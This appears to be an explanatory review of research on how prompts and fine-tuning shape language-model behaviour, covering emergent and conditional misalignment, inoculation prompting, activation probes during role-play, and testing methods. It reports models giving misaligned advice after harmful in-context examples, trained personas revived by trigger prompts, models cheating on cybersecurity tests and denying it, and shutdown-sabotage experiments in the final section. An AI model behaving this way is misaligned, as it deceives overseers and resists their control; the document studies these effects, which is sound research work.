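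"Behaviour" covers two quite different measurements. One dilemma in the debates concerns street artists who lack a permit for loudspeakers. To get a stated position, the researchers had the model choose between two statements about the case. To measure behaviour, they told the model that it was a city official and asked what it would decide. Another model then judged which side the decision supported. The decision is still a written opinion on the same case, so unsurprisingly it often changed along with the stated position.

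The political topics are a better test because the model acts through software tools. In one example, it runs a border checkpoint and must approve or deny each traveller. It refused entry to a French business traveller without documents, and the judging model counted this as support for stricter immigration controls. That label is questionable, since an official with any political views might do the same.

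Another problem is that a model may give different answers to the same question by chance. If it supports the artists 80% of the time, two independent answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, even without any debate. Geng and colleagues don't report how often answers change when they just ask again. They test whether the share of answers that change after reading is greater than zero, but random variation alone would push it above zero, because a share can't be negative.

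Chance can't explain all of the changes, though. In tests of one-sided persuasion with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, decisions changed more often as the conversation grew from two rounds to ten, whereas random variation would give roughly the same rate at every length. Models' positions also tended to move towards the politics of the texts they read. On a scale from 0 to 100, Grok 4 moved an average of 10 to 56 points from its original positions after each of seven conservative works, but about one point or less after each of seven progressive works. Models started out mostly progressive, so they had less room to move in that direction.

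The results differ from those of the persona studies partly because the contexts contained different information. A list of agreeable traits doesn't mention moral dilemmas, so the model has to infer what such a character would do when a user disagrees. A debate includes ten rounds of arguments about the same case the researchers ask about afterwards, along with any concessions the model has made.

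The studies also measured change differently, with Geng and colleagues counting changes in either direction and Han and colleagues looking for a consistent rise or fall in sycophancy. If a persona made a model give in more on half the dilemmas and less on the other half, many answers would change but Han and colleagues' regression would show no effect. The persona results are therefore good evidence that trait descriptions are a weak way to control behavior, but not that prompts in general change only wording.

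### Whether the effect spreads

Geng and colleagues tested whether a text can change a model's answers on topics that the text hardly discusses. They took three conservative works and removed the sentences most closely related to each political topic. On ten topics, Grok 4 still changed its position 83% to 90% of the time, about as often as it did after reading the full text. They conclude that the overall framing of a work matters more than its specific information.

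Their evidence for this is limited. The relevant sentences alone changed Grok 4's position 77% to 90% of the time, so specific information was also enough to change it. Removing at most 200 sentences from a long book also probably leaves many related arguments in place.

Harmful examples provide a stronger test. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly on other subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Afonin and colleagues found that examples in a prompt can have the same effect without changing the weights. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Afonin's team explained this as a conflict between safety and following the context. The effect grew with instructions to prioritise the context.

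On the Bayesian account, several answers that recommend reckless investments are evidence that the speaker is reckless, and a reckless speaker would also give bad advice about friendship or travel. The same answers should have much less effect if the context attributes them to somebody else.

Liu and colleagues tested this by presenting the same harmful answers in two ways. They used sets of eight answers that gave risky financial advice or encouraged dangerous sports. In one version, each answer followed a user's question as an example of how to respond, and the prompt ended with a space for the next response. In the other, the answers appeared as excerpts from documents, without the users' questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered 64 questions, mostly on other subjects.

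When the financial answers were given as examples, 30.6% of Gemini's replies were misaligned, compared with 0.6% when the same answers appeared as documents. For sports, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%. In both fields, all ten sets of answers produced more misaligned replies as examples than as documents. The gap was almost as large on 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, health or crime. One question came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. Gemini advised them to cut off social support to force themselves to adapt when it had seen the examples, but suggested learning the language gradually and building a community when it had seen the documents.

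A model judged the replies, but human raters who didn't know which prompt produced each reply found nearly the same gap. In a sample of 80 replies per condition, they rated 31.3% of the replies that followed financial examples as misaligned, and none of the replies that followed financial documents.

Further tests with one set of financial answers show which features of the prompt mattered.

| How the prompt presented the answers | Misaligned replies |
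|---|---|
| Examples of how to respond | 37.5% |
| Document excerpts | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as bad examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| A log of an assistant's responses | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue its pattern | 52.3% |
| Document excerpts, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

A simple Bayesian account does not easily explain the log result. On that account, a record of an assistant's own bad answers should be strong evidence about who is speaking, but it had little effect unless the prompt also told the model to continue the pattern. The same was true when the harmful answers appeared as real earlier turns in the conversation. Without the instruction, at most 4.8% of replies were misaligned.

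The two highest rates in the table may mostly reflect obedience to the instruction, which asked the model to keep the attitude and decision rule of the earlier text. If that text is reckless, following the instruction produces reckless replies. When safe answers of matching length replaced the reckless text, the same instruction produced no misaligned replies. The comparison between examples and documents is better evidence that the attitude spreads, because neither prompt explicitly asked the model to continue it.

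The effect also depended on the model. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap between examples and documents, at 10.9 percentage points for finance. When Grok was asked to continue the pattern, 35.2% of its replies were misaligned if the harmful financial answers appeared in its own earlier turns, but fewer than 2% were if the answers came from a software tool, whereas Gemini followed the pattern from both sources.

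GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap between examples and documents. Several open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent gap, even with 128 examples, and most of them refused or became incoherent. In Gemini, the financial gap was largest with two to eight examples and shrank with more because refusals increased. Personas instead followed an S-curve, with each added example making the persona more likely.

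When Liu and colleagues gave Gemini prompts that explicitly asked it to continue the harmful pattern, 40% to 56% of its replies were misaligned. After they added a system message that marked the harmful text as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 replies in each condition were misaligned. They didn't test prompts adapted to get around such a message.

### Looking for facts in the activations

A model can give a false answer while its activations still contain information about the true one. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this information in Gemma 3 27B. They prepared yes-or-no questions about basic facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They gave the model each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and recorded the activations at the answer token.

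They then used logistic regression to find the direction in these activations that best separated factual answers from non-factual ones. For each question q and answer a, the regression gives a score φ(q, a), which is higher the more factual the answer appears along this direction. The margin adds up the differences over all the questions:

margin = Σ [φ(q, factual answer) − φ(q, non-factual answer)]

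If the factual answer to one question scores 3 and the other answer scores −2, the question contributes 5 to the margin. If the scores change to −1 and 2 after a conversation, it contributes −3. A negative total means the direction now ranks the false answers as more factual than the true ones.

A simple test showed that such a direction may not measure factuality at all. Lampinen and colleagues told the model it was "opposite day" and asked it to answer every question with the opposite of the truth. Within three turns, the margin became negative, even for basic science. The direction may have represented whichever answer the situation called for, which is normally the true one. To find a new direction that would identify the true answer even when the model was supposed to give the false one, the researchers used both ordinary and opposite-day prompts.

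They used this stricter direction to study two conversations. One was a published exchange with another model about whether that model was conscious. In the other, a model described the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. The researchers replayed both conversations as if Gemma had written them. In both, the margin for general facts stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the conversation's subject became negative.

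The model's answers changed in a similar way, as these accuracy figures show.

| Questions about | No earlier text | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

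The consciousness figures need some caution because the scoring counts a denial of conscious experience as the factual answer, and philosophers dispute the question. The researchers added the chakra conversation partly because its answers are less ambiguous. The change there wasn't entirely confined to chakras, since accuracy on the model's identity also fell by 27 points.

A researcher's live conversation with Gemma about consciousness had a similar effect to the replayed one. Stories had much less effect. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the margin for questions about that story. A story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious changed the margin somewhat more.

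This resembles the difference between examples and documents in Gemini. In both studies, text had a stronger effect when it gave the model a part to continue than when it was clearly someone else's material or fiction. But the stories and conversations also differed in content, so framing may not explain the whole difference.

Larger models changed more. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion version, perhaps because the smallest model makes less use of a long context. The study covers only a few conversations. The researchers measured activations after the answer token, so their margins don't show that these activations caused the model's answers.

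### The limits of repetition

A conversation can reverse a model's answers, but repeating a claim may have only a limited effect. Hu and colleagues followed a question with up to 1,000 copies of the same assertion, using six models with about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The models' answer probabilities changed at first and then levelled off.

Repeating an assertion in a prompt has less and less effect because of how attention works. Suppose an attention head gives the question a total weight of 10 and each copy of the assertion a weight of 1, before scaling the weights to add up to 1. Ten copies then get 50% of the attention, 100 get 91% and 1,000 get 99%. Since all the copies have the same content, the last 900 hardly change the head's output. Hu and colleagues proved more generally that, in a common type of transformer with unlimited context length, the activations that determine the next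 token approach a fixed limit as the number of copies grows.

This limit differs between questions and between models. Enough repetition will change the model's answer if the limit favours the asserted answer, but not if it favours the original one. On average across the models, estimates of the limit correctly indicated whether the answer had changed about 80% to 86% of the time. The estimates used activations from the same long prompts, so this result is more a check on the theory than a forecast.

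The result doesn't conflict with the changes after debates and role-play, because the repeated assertions added no new arguments or evidence. On a Bayesian view, 1,000 identical copies of a claim are poor evidence, since anyone who can write it once can easily copy it. The persona experiments that produced S-curves used different examples, each of which could add information about the speaker.

### Changed belief or played role

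A negative margin may mean that the model has changed its belief for the length of the conversation. It could also mean that the model is playing a character for whom the false answer is correct, while its activations still contain information about the true answer. Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-play interpretation. They tested a script in which two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the margin swung depending on which side the model was playing.

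They also added one exchange to the end of the chakra conversation, in which the model reviewed and criticised its earlier replies. This moved the margin a good part of the way back towards its original value, although it remained negative. Such quick reversals look more like a change of role than a change of belief, but they don't settle the matter, because a belief that depended entirely on the context could change just as quickly.

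The researchers also cite the similar effects of replayed and live conversations as a sign of role-play. This seems weaker evidence than the argument between two copies. A model reads its earlier replies as text, and the software formats a replayed script exactly the same way, so the model would respond similarly whether or not it was role-playing.

A more direct test is to give a model a character with known false beliefs. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) did this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, using 10 historical people and 5 general character types from past eras. For Darwin, one false statement was that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, which people of his time believed. The researchers compared such statements with false ones on similar topics that the character would have rejected. They scored both kinds with a probe, a simple classifier trained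 to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations.

With the system prompts, Llama 3.3 70B identified as the assigned character in every test, but the scores of the character's false beliefs moved only a little towards those of true statements. Biographical examples in the prompt had a similarly small effect. The role still had some influence, since for all 15 characters the system prompt lowered scores less for false statements the character would have believed than for statements it would have rejected.

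These results support the role-play interpretation, but they don't explain why the margin reversed in Gemma. Sturgeon and colleagues used different models from Lampinen and colleagues, and a long conversation may have a stronger effect than a description of a character. The subject may matter too. Gemma was already less accurate about chakras and consciousness than about general facts, and its general facts held steady, as most of Llama's did. The placement of the statements probably doesn't explain the reversal. Sturgeon and colleagues mainly measured statements in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues measured the assistant's own answers, but moving the statements into the assistant's turn made little difference.

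The result may also reflect a flaw in the probe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight existing probes and found that many failed to flag falsehoods that models produced while playing 15 characters who contradict established facts. A new probe did separate true statements from false ones during role-play, and it still worked when tested against misleading cues. Information about the truth can therefore remain in the activations even when an older probe fails to detect it. Running the new probe on the chakra conversation would help show whether this was also true of Gemma.

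The same study counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts the assistant's default belief, even when the statement fits the character. This definition assumes that the default belief persists during role-play, which is in dispute. The probe's success makes that assumption more plausible, but it doesn't show that the model uses the information it detects when answering.

Steering results are another reason not to treat a fixed direction as a direct measure of belief. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction at the token before the answer that pushed Gemma towards "Yes" when there was no earlier conversation. Adding the same vector after the chakra conversation pushed it towards "No". The vector still worked as expected after the consciousness conversation, so a probe or steering vector that works in one long context may fail in another.

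## How prompting differs from training

A developer who wants a chatbot to talk like a pirate can say so in the system prompt or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. The first answer might look the same either way. The prompt's effect is mathematically equivalent to a temporary change of weights, but it lasts only while the prompt is in the context. Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, so the model still talks like a pirate in a new session with no system prompt.

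Some methods fall between prompting and training. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, often less than 1% of the model's total, that software can add to a model or leave out. *SkillCore* (2026) describes LatentSkill, a system that converts written instructions for an agent into adapters. The software still has to select and load the right adapter for each task, so the change is in the weights but lasts only while the adapter is loaded.

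### Trained and prompted personas

Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, simulated meetings of an appeals court, a school board and a district council, with a language model speaking for each participant. Some models had only a detailed persona in the system prompt. Others were also fine-tuned on transcripts of real meetings. A classifier correctly identified the speaker for 11% to 20% of the lines from models that were only prompted, and for 20% to 33% of the lines from fine-tuned models.

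The table shows how many percentage points the classifier's accuracy changed between the first and last tenth of a meeting. In the tagged runs, each line began with a label for what the speaker was doing, such as proposing a motion.

| Model | Prompt only | Fine-tuned | Prompt only, tagged | Fine-tuned, tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −18 | −5 | −14 | +3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −4 | −9 | +1 | −3 |
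| Qwen 2.5 72B | −10 | +10 | −12 | +8 |

Training prevented most of the decline in GPT-OSS and Qwen but not in Llama, which declined little without it. These are averages over only three sets of meetings, with standard errors of up to 16 points. Fine-tuning didn't make the models steadier on a second measure, whether a line could plausibly have come from the speaker. The software also kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of the conversation, so the system prompt was never followed by a long history.

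When Merrill and Srivastava removed the persona description or the whole system prompt, the prompted models lost much of their resemblance to the speakers and often produced generic summaries. The fine-tuned models depended less on the prompt and often worked better with short prompts than long ones.

Training can also make a model better at following a persona that stays in the prompt. Without such training, a simulated patient with depression might become cheerful after a few turns of therapy. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to simulate patients, students and chat partners. Another model judged whether each line fitted the persona, and those judgements served as the reward. Consistency rose by 58.5% for chat partners, 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients, and it stayed high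 in longer conversations.

The measured gain may be inflated because a model's judgements served as both the training reward and the main test, although human ratings of ten dialogues agreed with the result. Training didn't store any one patient in the weights, since every test conversation still had a persona in its prompt. How fast a prompted persona fades therefore depends partly on how developers trained the model to treat prompts.

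Contrary text can override even a persona that was trained into a model's weights. For example, persona jailbreaks often override the default assistant, which is a trained persona. Unlike a prompted character, though, the default assistant tends to return during a long conversation without anyone asking for it.

### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

A fine-tuned model can learn a fact and still fail to use it. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), researchers trained a small GPT-3 model on invented facts that linked names with descriptions. The model gave the right name for a description 99.9% of the time when it had learned the fact in that order, but it never got the reverse right. When the fact was in the prompt, GPT-3 models of four sizes reversed it 97% to 100% of the time. The prompt also contained three worked examples of the task, which gave it an advantage in the comparison.

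In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Flash to make a fairer comparison. They used the same kind of invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of a film called "A Journey Through Time". One version of the model had the whole training set in its context, and another was fine-tuned on it. Both then had to choose which of four names matched a description.

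The model with the data in context was almost always right, while the fine-tuned model was almost never right, which is worse than the 25% expected from guessing. The fine-tuned model always chose a name that had followed a description in training, and the correct name had never appeared in that position.

The training loss may explain why a model can learn a fact in one direction but not the other. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of..." rewards a higher p(description | name), but the loss for that sentence has no term for p(name | description). The rules of probability relate the two quantities, but nothing forces the network's estimates to follow those rules. When the sentence is in the context, the model can use attention to retrieve either half from the other.

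The advantage of context was smaller in other tests. In one, the model had to work out how glon compare with femp from nonsense statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". In another, which used a larger set of facts about invented categories, fine-tuned models reversed some relations, perhaps because other facts in the set supported the same conclusion. Neither method did well on categories with only one fact in the data. The study covers only one model, and its largest datasets were cut to an eighth of their size for the context tests because long contexts caused interference.

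Lampinen and colleagues combined the two methods. They had a model read the training data in context and write out rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, then added this text to the fine-tuning set. With this addition, fine-tuning did about as well on the celebrities as having the data in context, and did better in many of the tests on invented categories.

### Narrow lessons that spread

Training can also generalise too widely, as in emergent misalignment. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code in 2025, the models also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model. The misalignment didn't appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for teaching.

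The training loss may explain both this and the reversal failure, though they look like opposites. If a malicious author is more likely than a helpful one to write insecure code, making the assistant more malicious lowers the loss on every training example, whereas learning to reverse a fact doesn't lower it on any. Harmful examples in a prompt can have a similarly broad effect on some models, but only within that conversation.

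A behavior learned in training may appear only under certain prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt asked it to format its answers as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0%. With the same system prompt, a model trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

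The same pattern appeared with subject matter. One model had learned to give poisonous recipes for fish and safe recipes for everything else. It gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Fine-tuning always changes the weights, but testing a model with an empty context doesn't always show the effects.

### Moving a prompt's effect into the weights

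Context distillation turns a prompted behaviour into a trained one. As *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) explains, the same model acts as both teacher and student, and only the teacher has the prompt. In its simplest form, the method has three steps:

1. Give the model the prompt, such as "answer like a pirate", and collect its replies to many ordinary questions.
2. Delete the prompt, leaving pairs of questions and pirate replies.
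3. Fine-tune the model on these pairs, so that it learns to give such replies without the prompt.

A weakness of this version is that the student practises only on the teacher's text, whereas in use it has to continue its own. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reverses the roles in the first step. The student answers without the prompt, and the teacher, which has the prompt, supplies its own probabilities for each next token of that answer. Training then reduces this total:

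Σₜ Σᵥ p_student(v) × log [p_student(v) / p_teacher(v)]

The outer sum runs over positions in the answer and the inner one over possible tokens. Suppose the only possible openings are "Arr" and "The". The teacher assigns "Arr" a probability of 90% and the student assigns it 10%, so the first position adds 2.54 bits. If training raises the student's probability to 50%, that term falls to 0.74 bits. At 90% it reaches zero, and the student opens its answers as if the prompt were there.

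Developers now use such methods to teach agents reusable skills. *SkillCore* describes one method that gradually withdraws the written instructions during reinforcement learning. However, distillation teaches only the behavior that the practice questions elicit, so the student model is unlikely to learn a rule in the prompt if none of the questions involves it.

### Prompts that limit what training teaches

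Training a model with a prompt that asks for a behaviour can keep the model from showing that behaviour once the prompt is removed. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English, though often still in capitals.

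The same method reduced emergent misalignment. A model trained on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" still wrote insecure code once the prompt was removed, but it was much less misaligned on other subjects.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training has less to correct. This could work because the pressure to raise the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Without the prompt, a Spanish word might have a probability of 1%, which gives a pressure of 0.99. If the prompt raises the probability to 95%, the pressure is only 0.05. The prompt doesn't mention capitals, so the model still has to learn to write in them.

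In one experiment, researchers invented a character called Bob and trained a model to associate him with Spanish. A prompt that relied on such an invented association worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned the association.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) report mostly consistent results in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained models on flawed data, including code that passed only the test shown in the question. In four of five cases, prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training also inoculated better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, a base model didn't follow any of the prompts before training, yet some of them still worked. Perhaps the model learned to follow them during training, but the simple account doesn't predict this. Wording also mattered, as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery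 far more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

Inoculation may hide a trait until a prompt triggers it, rather than remove it. Dubiński and colleagues used training data that led GPT-4.1 to call itself Hitler in 31% of replies when a question asked for a particular answer format. They inoculated the model by training it with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In seven of ten training runs, the rate without a system prompt fell to 1% or less. Restoring the inoculation prompt raised it to nearly 100%. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also made the model call itself Hitler in many replies, so text that forbids a trained behaviour can trigger it.

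*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Prompts brought back more of the behaviour when their activations were closer to those of the inoculation prompt, and this similarity predicted their effect better than similarity of wording did. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a related problem with an invented token that marked unsafe training data, where negating the prompt that contained the token often still led to misaligned behaviour.

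The size of the problem varies. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the Hitler persona in every run, and only very similar prompts revived it. In another experiment, where GPT-4.1 learned to tell obvious lies, restoring the inoculation prompt led to misaligned answers about 22% of the time if another model had written the training replies, but about 12% if GPT-4.1 had written them.

### Does post-training mostly select a style?

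The superficial alignment hypothesis implies that a prompt could replace much of post-training. Zhou and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in 2023 after turning a base model into a capable assistant, LIMA, with only 1,000 examples.

Later that year, Lin and colleagues compared base and post-trained models token by token. They gave a base model part of a post-trained model's reply and checked how highly it ranked the reply's next token. At most positions, both models had the same first choice. Many of the differences were in stylistic words, such as transitions and disclaimers.

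This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the base model was given the post-trained model's words as context. Once a reply has begun "I'm sorry, but", a base model will probably continue with a refusal too. Two models could choose the same token in 99 of 100 positions and differ only on the first, which determines whether the reply helps or refuses.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues made the hypothesis testable by measuring how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define:

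C(T at δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or adapter weights. The hypothesis says that, with a pretrained model, this program can be short for many difficult tasks. Without help, pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%.

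For Olmo 3 7B, the best very short programs were mostly prompts, and they raised scores modestly. Longer programs that trained the model on examples did better, and the best scores came from programs containing adapter weights. Reaching the pretrained model's highest maths score took a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond 10,000 bits made little difference, though post-training had included practice data for this test. These figures are upper limits on the length needed, since a shorter program may exist.

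*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reaches a more critical conclusion. It defines superficial knowledge as whatever a base model can gain from retraining only its final layer. Retraining that layer was enough to make the model safe and less toxic, but left a gap in maths and truthfulness. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that simple adaptations don't have to be limited to the last layer, and they found shorter programs that scored higher. Both results fit a moderate version of the hypothesis, in which a little information produces much of the improvement but the best performance needs more.

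A short prompt that turns a base model into a useful assistant has changed much more than the model's wording. This result supports the hypothesis about post-training, but none of this evidence shows that the effects of prompts are superficial.

### What prompts cannot do

Text prompts can't specify every task, as Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) show with a counting argument in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 27 ways to assign a one-token answer to each one-token question. A one-token prompt has only three possible values, so it can select at most three of the 27. Training could store any of the 27 in the weights of a large enough network.

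Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove a similar result for longer prompts. They also show that a prompt much shorter than the required answers will probably not enable a model to do a task it otherwise fails. A prompt that is far too long tends to make the model give the same answer to every question of the same length that ends in the same token. Prompts whose length grows in proportion to the task avoid both problems. These results concern idealised tasks, so they don't give a best length for a system prompt.

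The other limit Petrov and colleagues found is that a prompt can reduce the attention a head gives to the words in a question, but can't change their relative shares. Suppose a head gives three words 60%, 30% and 10% of its attention. A prompt that takes half the attention reduces these to 30%, 15% and 5%, but the first word still gets twice as much as the second. Training can reverse the order by changing the query and key matrices.

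In one experiment, a small transformer had learned to sort numbers in ascending order. Fine-tuning taught it to sort them in descending order, but prefix-tuning did not, even though prefix-tuning feeds trained vectors into every layer and can do anything a text prompt can.

The fixed ratios hold exactly only if the prompt hasn't changed the question's vectors, which is true in the first layer but not in later ones. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes changed attention patterns significantly in language models, with longer prefixes changing them more, and concludes that fixed attention isn't why prefix-tuning performs badly. The sorting result still shows that a prefix can fail where fine-tuning succeeds, but the attention argument may not explain failures in large models.

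The Bayesian account gives a different reason for such failures. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) considers a model trained on coins whose chance of heads, r, could be anything from 0 to 1. After h heads and t tails, its belief about r is proportional to rʰ(1 − r)ᵗ, which has a single peak. If every new coin has either a 20% or an 80% chance of heads, the right starting belief has two peaks, which no series of flips in a prompt can produce. Even prompts made of freely adjustable vectors couldn't adapt the model perfectly to a mixture of two coins. Fine-tuning is more flexible because it can change how the model forms and updates its beliefs.

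A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors that need not correspond to any words. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) proved that the right soft prompt can make even an untrained one-layer transformer approximate any function in a broad class. Their prompt stores the function's values at many sample points, and attention averages the values at the points nearest the input. The prompt therefore contains almost all the information about the task, and it must be longer for the answer to be more accurate. People who type prompts can't do this, because they can only supply vectors that correspond to words.

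## How to tell prompt-following from a change in the model

Testers can't tell from a single reply whether a behaviour comes from the prompt or from training, so they have to vary the prompt and the model separately. They run the versions of the model from before and after the suspected change, each with and without the prompt, and count how often the behaviour appears in each case.

### Four rates

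Suppose users complain that a chatbot has flattered them more since its last update. The testers already have a prompt that makes the chatbot flatter users, and they run each of the four combinations 100 times. The table gives invented results for the old model and three possible sets of results for the new one.

| Model | Flattery without the prompt | Flattery with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 2% | 40% |
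| After the update, first possibility | 2% | 40% |
| After the update, second possibility | 30% | 45% |
| After the update, third possibility | 2% | 80% |

If the model still flatters people 2% of the time without the prompt and 40% with it, the testers have found an effect of the prompt and no sign of a change in the model. If the rates are 30% and 45%, training has changed the model, because it now flatters people more often when nothing in the context encourages it. If the rates are 2% and 80%, the model has also changed, but only in how it responds to the prompt. Testers who measured only the rate without the prompt would get 2% both times and miss this change.

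The last pattern occurs in real models. For example, Dubiński and colleagues' models showed misalignment mainly when a system prompt asked for Python strings.

The standard error of a rate p measured over n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 runs, it is 1.4 percentage points at 2% and 4.9 points at 40%. The difference between 40% and 45% has a standard error of about 7 points, so that 5-point rise could easily be chance. A rise from 2% to 30% is nearly six standard errors, and one from 40% to 80% is more than six. If the behaviour never appears in n runs, the true rate is probably below 3/n, which is 3% for 100 runs.

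This arithmetic treats the runs as independent. A hundred answers to one question are good evidence of how the model answers it, but poor evidence of how it answers other questions. In their experiments with harmful examples, Liu and colleagues therefore averaged repeated answers to the same question before comparing conditions. They estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole questions and whole sets of examples.

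In the second case, the model's response to the prompt may also have changed. Before the update, the prompt raised the odds of flattery from 2:98 to 40:60, a factor of about 33. If training had only raised the unprompted rate of flattery to 30%, the prompt should still multiply the odds by 33 and bring the rate to 93%. The table shows 45%, so either the new model responds less to the prompt, or fewer than half of the test questions give it a chance to flatter.

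Outsiders often can't run the old model. Liu and colleagues note that the name of a commercial model doesn't always refer to the same weights, so they recorded the date of each run and kept the raw output. A company can also change its system prompt without changing the weights, and someone who only uses the chatbot can't distinguish that from retraining.

### Controls

Adding a prompt makes the context longer, introduces particular words and may suggest a role for the model to play. Each control below tests one alternative explanation.

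| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| A fresh session with memory features off | Text left over from earlier conversations causes the behaviour |
| Unrelated text of equal length | Any text of that length would have the same effect |
| Paraphrased prompts | The result depends on one particular wording |
| The same content under another framing | The content has this effect however the prompt presents it |
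| A replayed transcript | The effect requires the model to have written its side of the conversation |
| A test of conduct as well as self-report | Only the model's description of itself has changed |

Researchers used several of these controls in the studies of shared grammar, harmful examples and the chakra conversation.

Liu and colleagues also checked that the gap between harmful examples and harmful documents didn't depend on one layout. They put the same harmful answers into four formats, including plain transcripts and two kinds of computer markup, and asked 35 new questions. Examples produced more misaligned replies than documents in every format, by 53 to 58 percentage points for financial advice and 51 to 68 for sports. These gaps are larger than the original ones partly because the new questions came from a set designed to bring out bad traits.

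A model's stated positions can change more or less often than its actions. Geng and colleagues found that after GPT-5 researched political topics on the web, its stated positions changed 1.7% of the time and its actions 9.9% of the time. After another model tried to persuade it with information, its stated positions changed 72.7% of the time and its actions 43.3% of the time. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, which may differ between the two measures.

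A model's account of what it did can be false, so it needs to be checked. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most of them wouldn't admit it when asked.

### Resistance to shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. The report started a debate about whether the models were trying to preserve themselves or were confused by their instructions.

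Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, built a similar environment at Google DeepMind and varied the instructions they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model ran a command to get each problem and had to submit its answers at the end. The third problem came with a notice that running the command again would shut the machine down. The researchers counted the model as complying only if it ran the command immediately. They ran 1,000 episodes of each version.

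| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown notice may come and the model must comply | 84% |
| Statement that this instruction takes precedence over all others | 100% |
| The same statement, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

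The 7% figure doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of episodes. It often tried to submit its answers early or save its results, and Palisade's measure counted only successful sabotage. Gemini also seemed unsure what the task was. In a third of the episodes where it failed to comply with the original version, it reasoned that the notice might be part of the challenge. With the advance warning, it failed to comply in fewer episodes, but it considered this possibility in 89% of them. In the discussion of the post, one of the researchers compared the situation to an escape room in which a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game early.

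Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the environment provides little evidence of a survival drive, though they don't rule one out. The last row of the table supports this conclusion, because a model that wanted to keep running would have the same reason to resist after finishing its work. The version with the replacement warning is less informative than it looks, because they added the threat only to the clearest instructions, which already produced full compliance. Adding it to the version with 84% compliance, where the rate had room to fall, would have made a weak preference for survival easier to detect.

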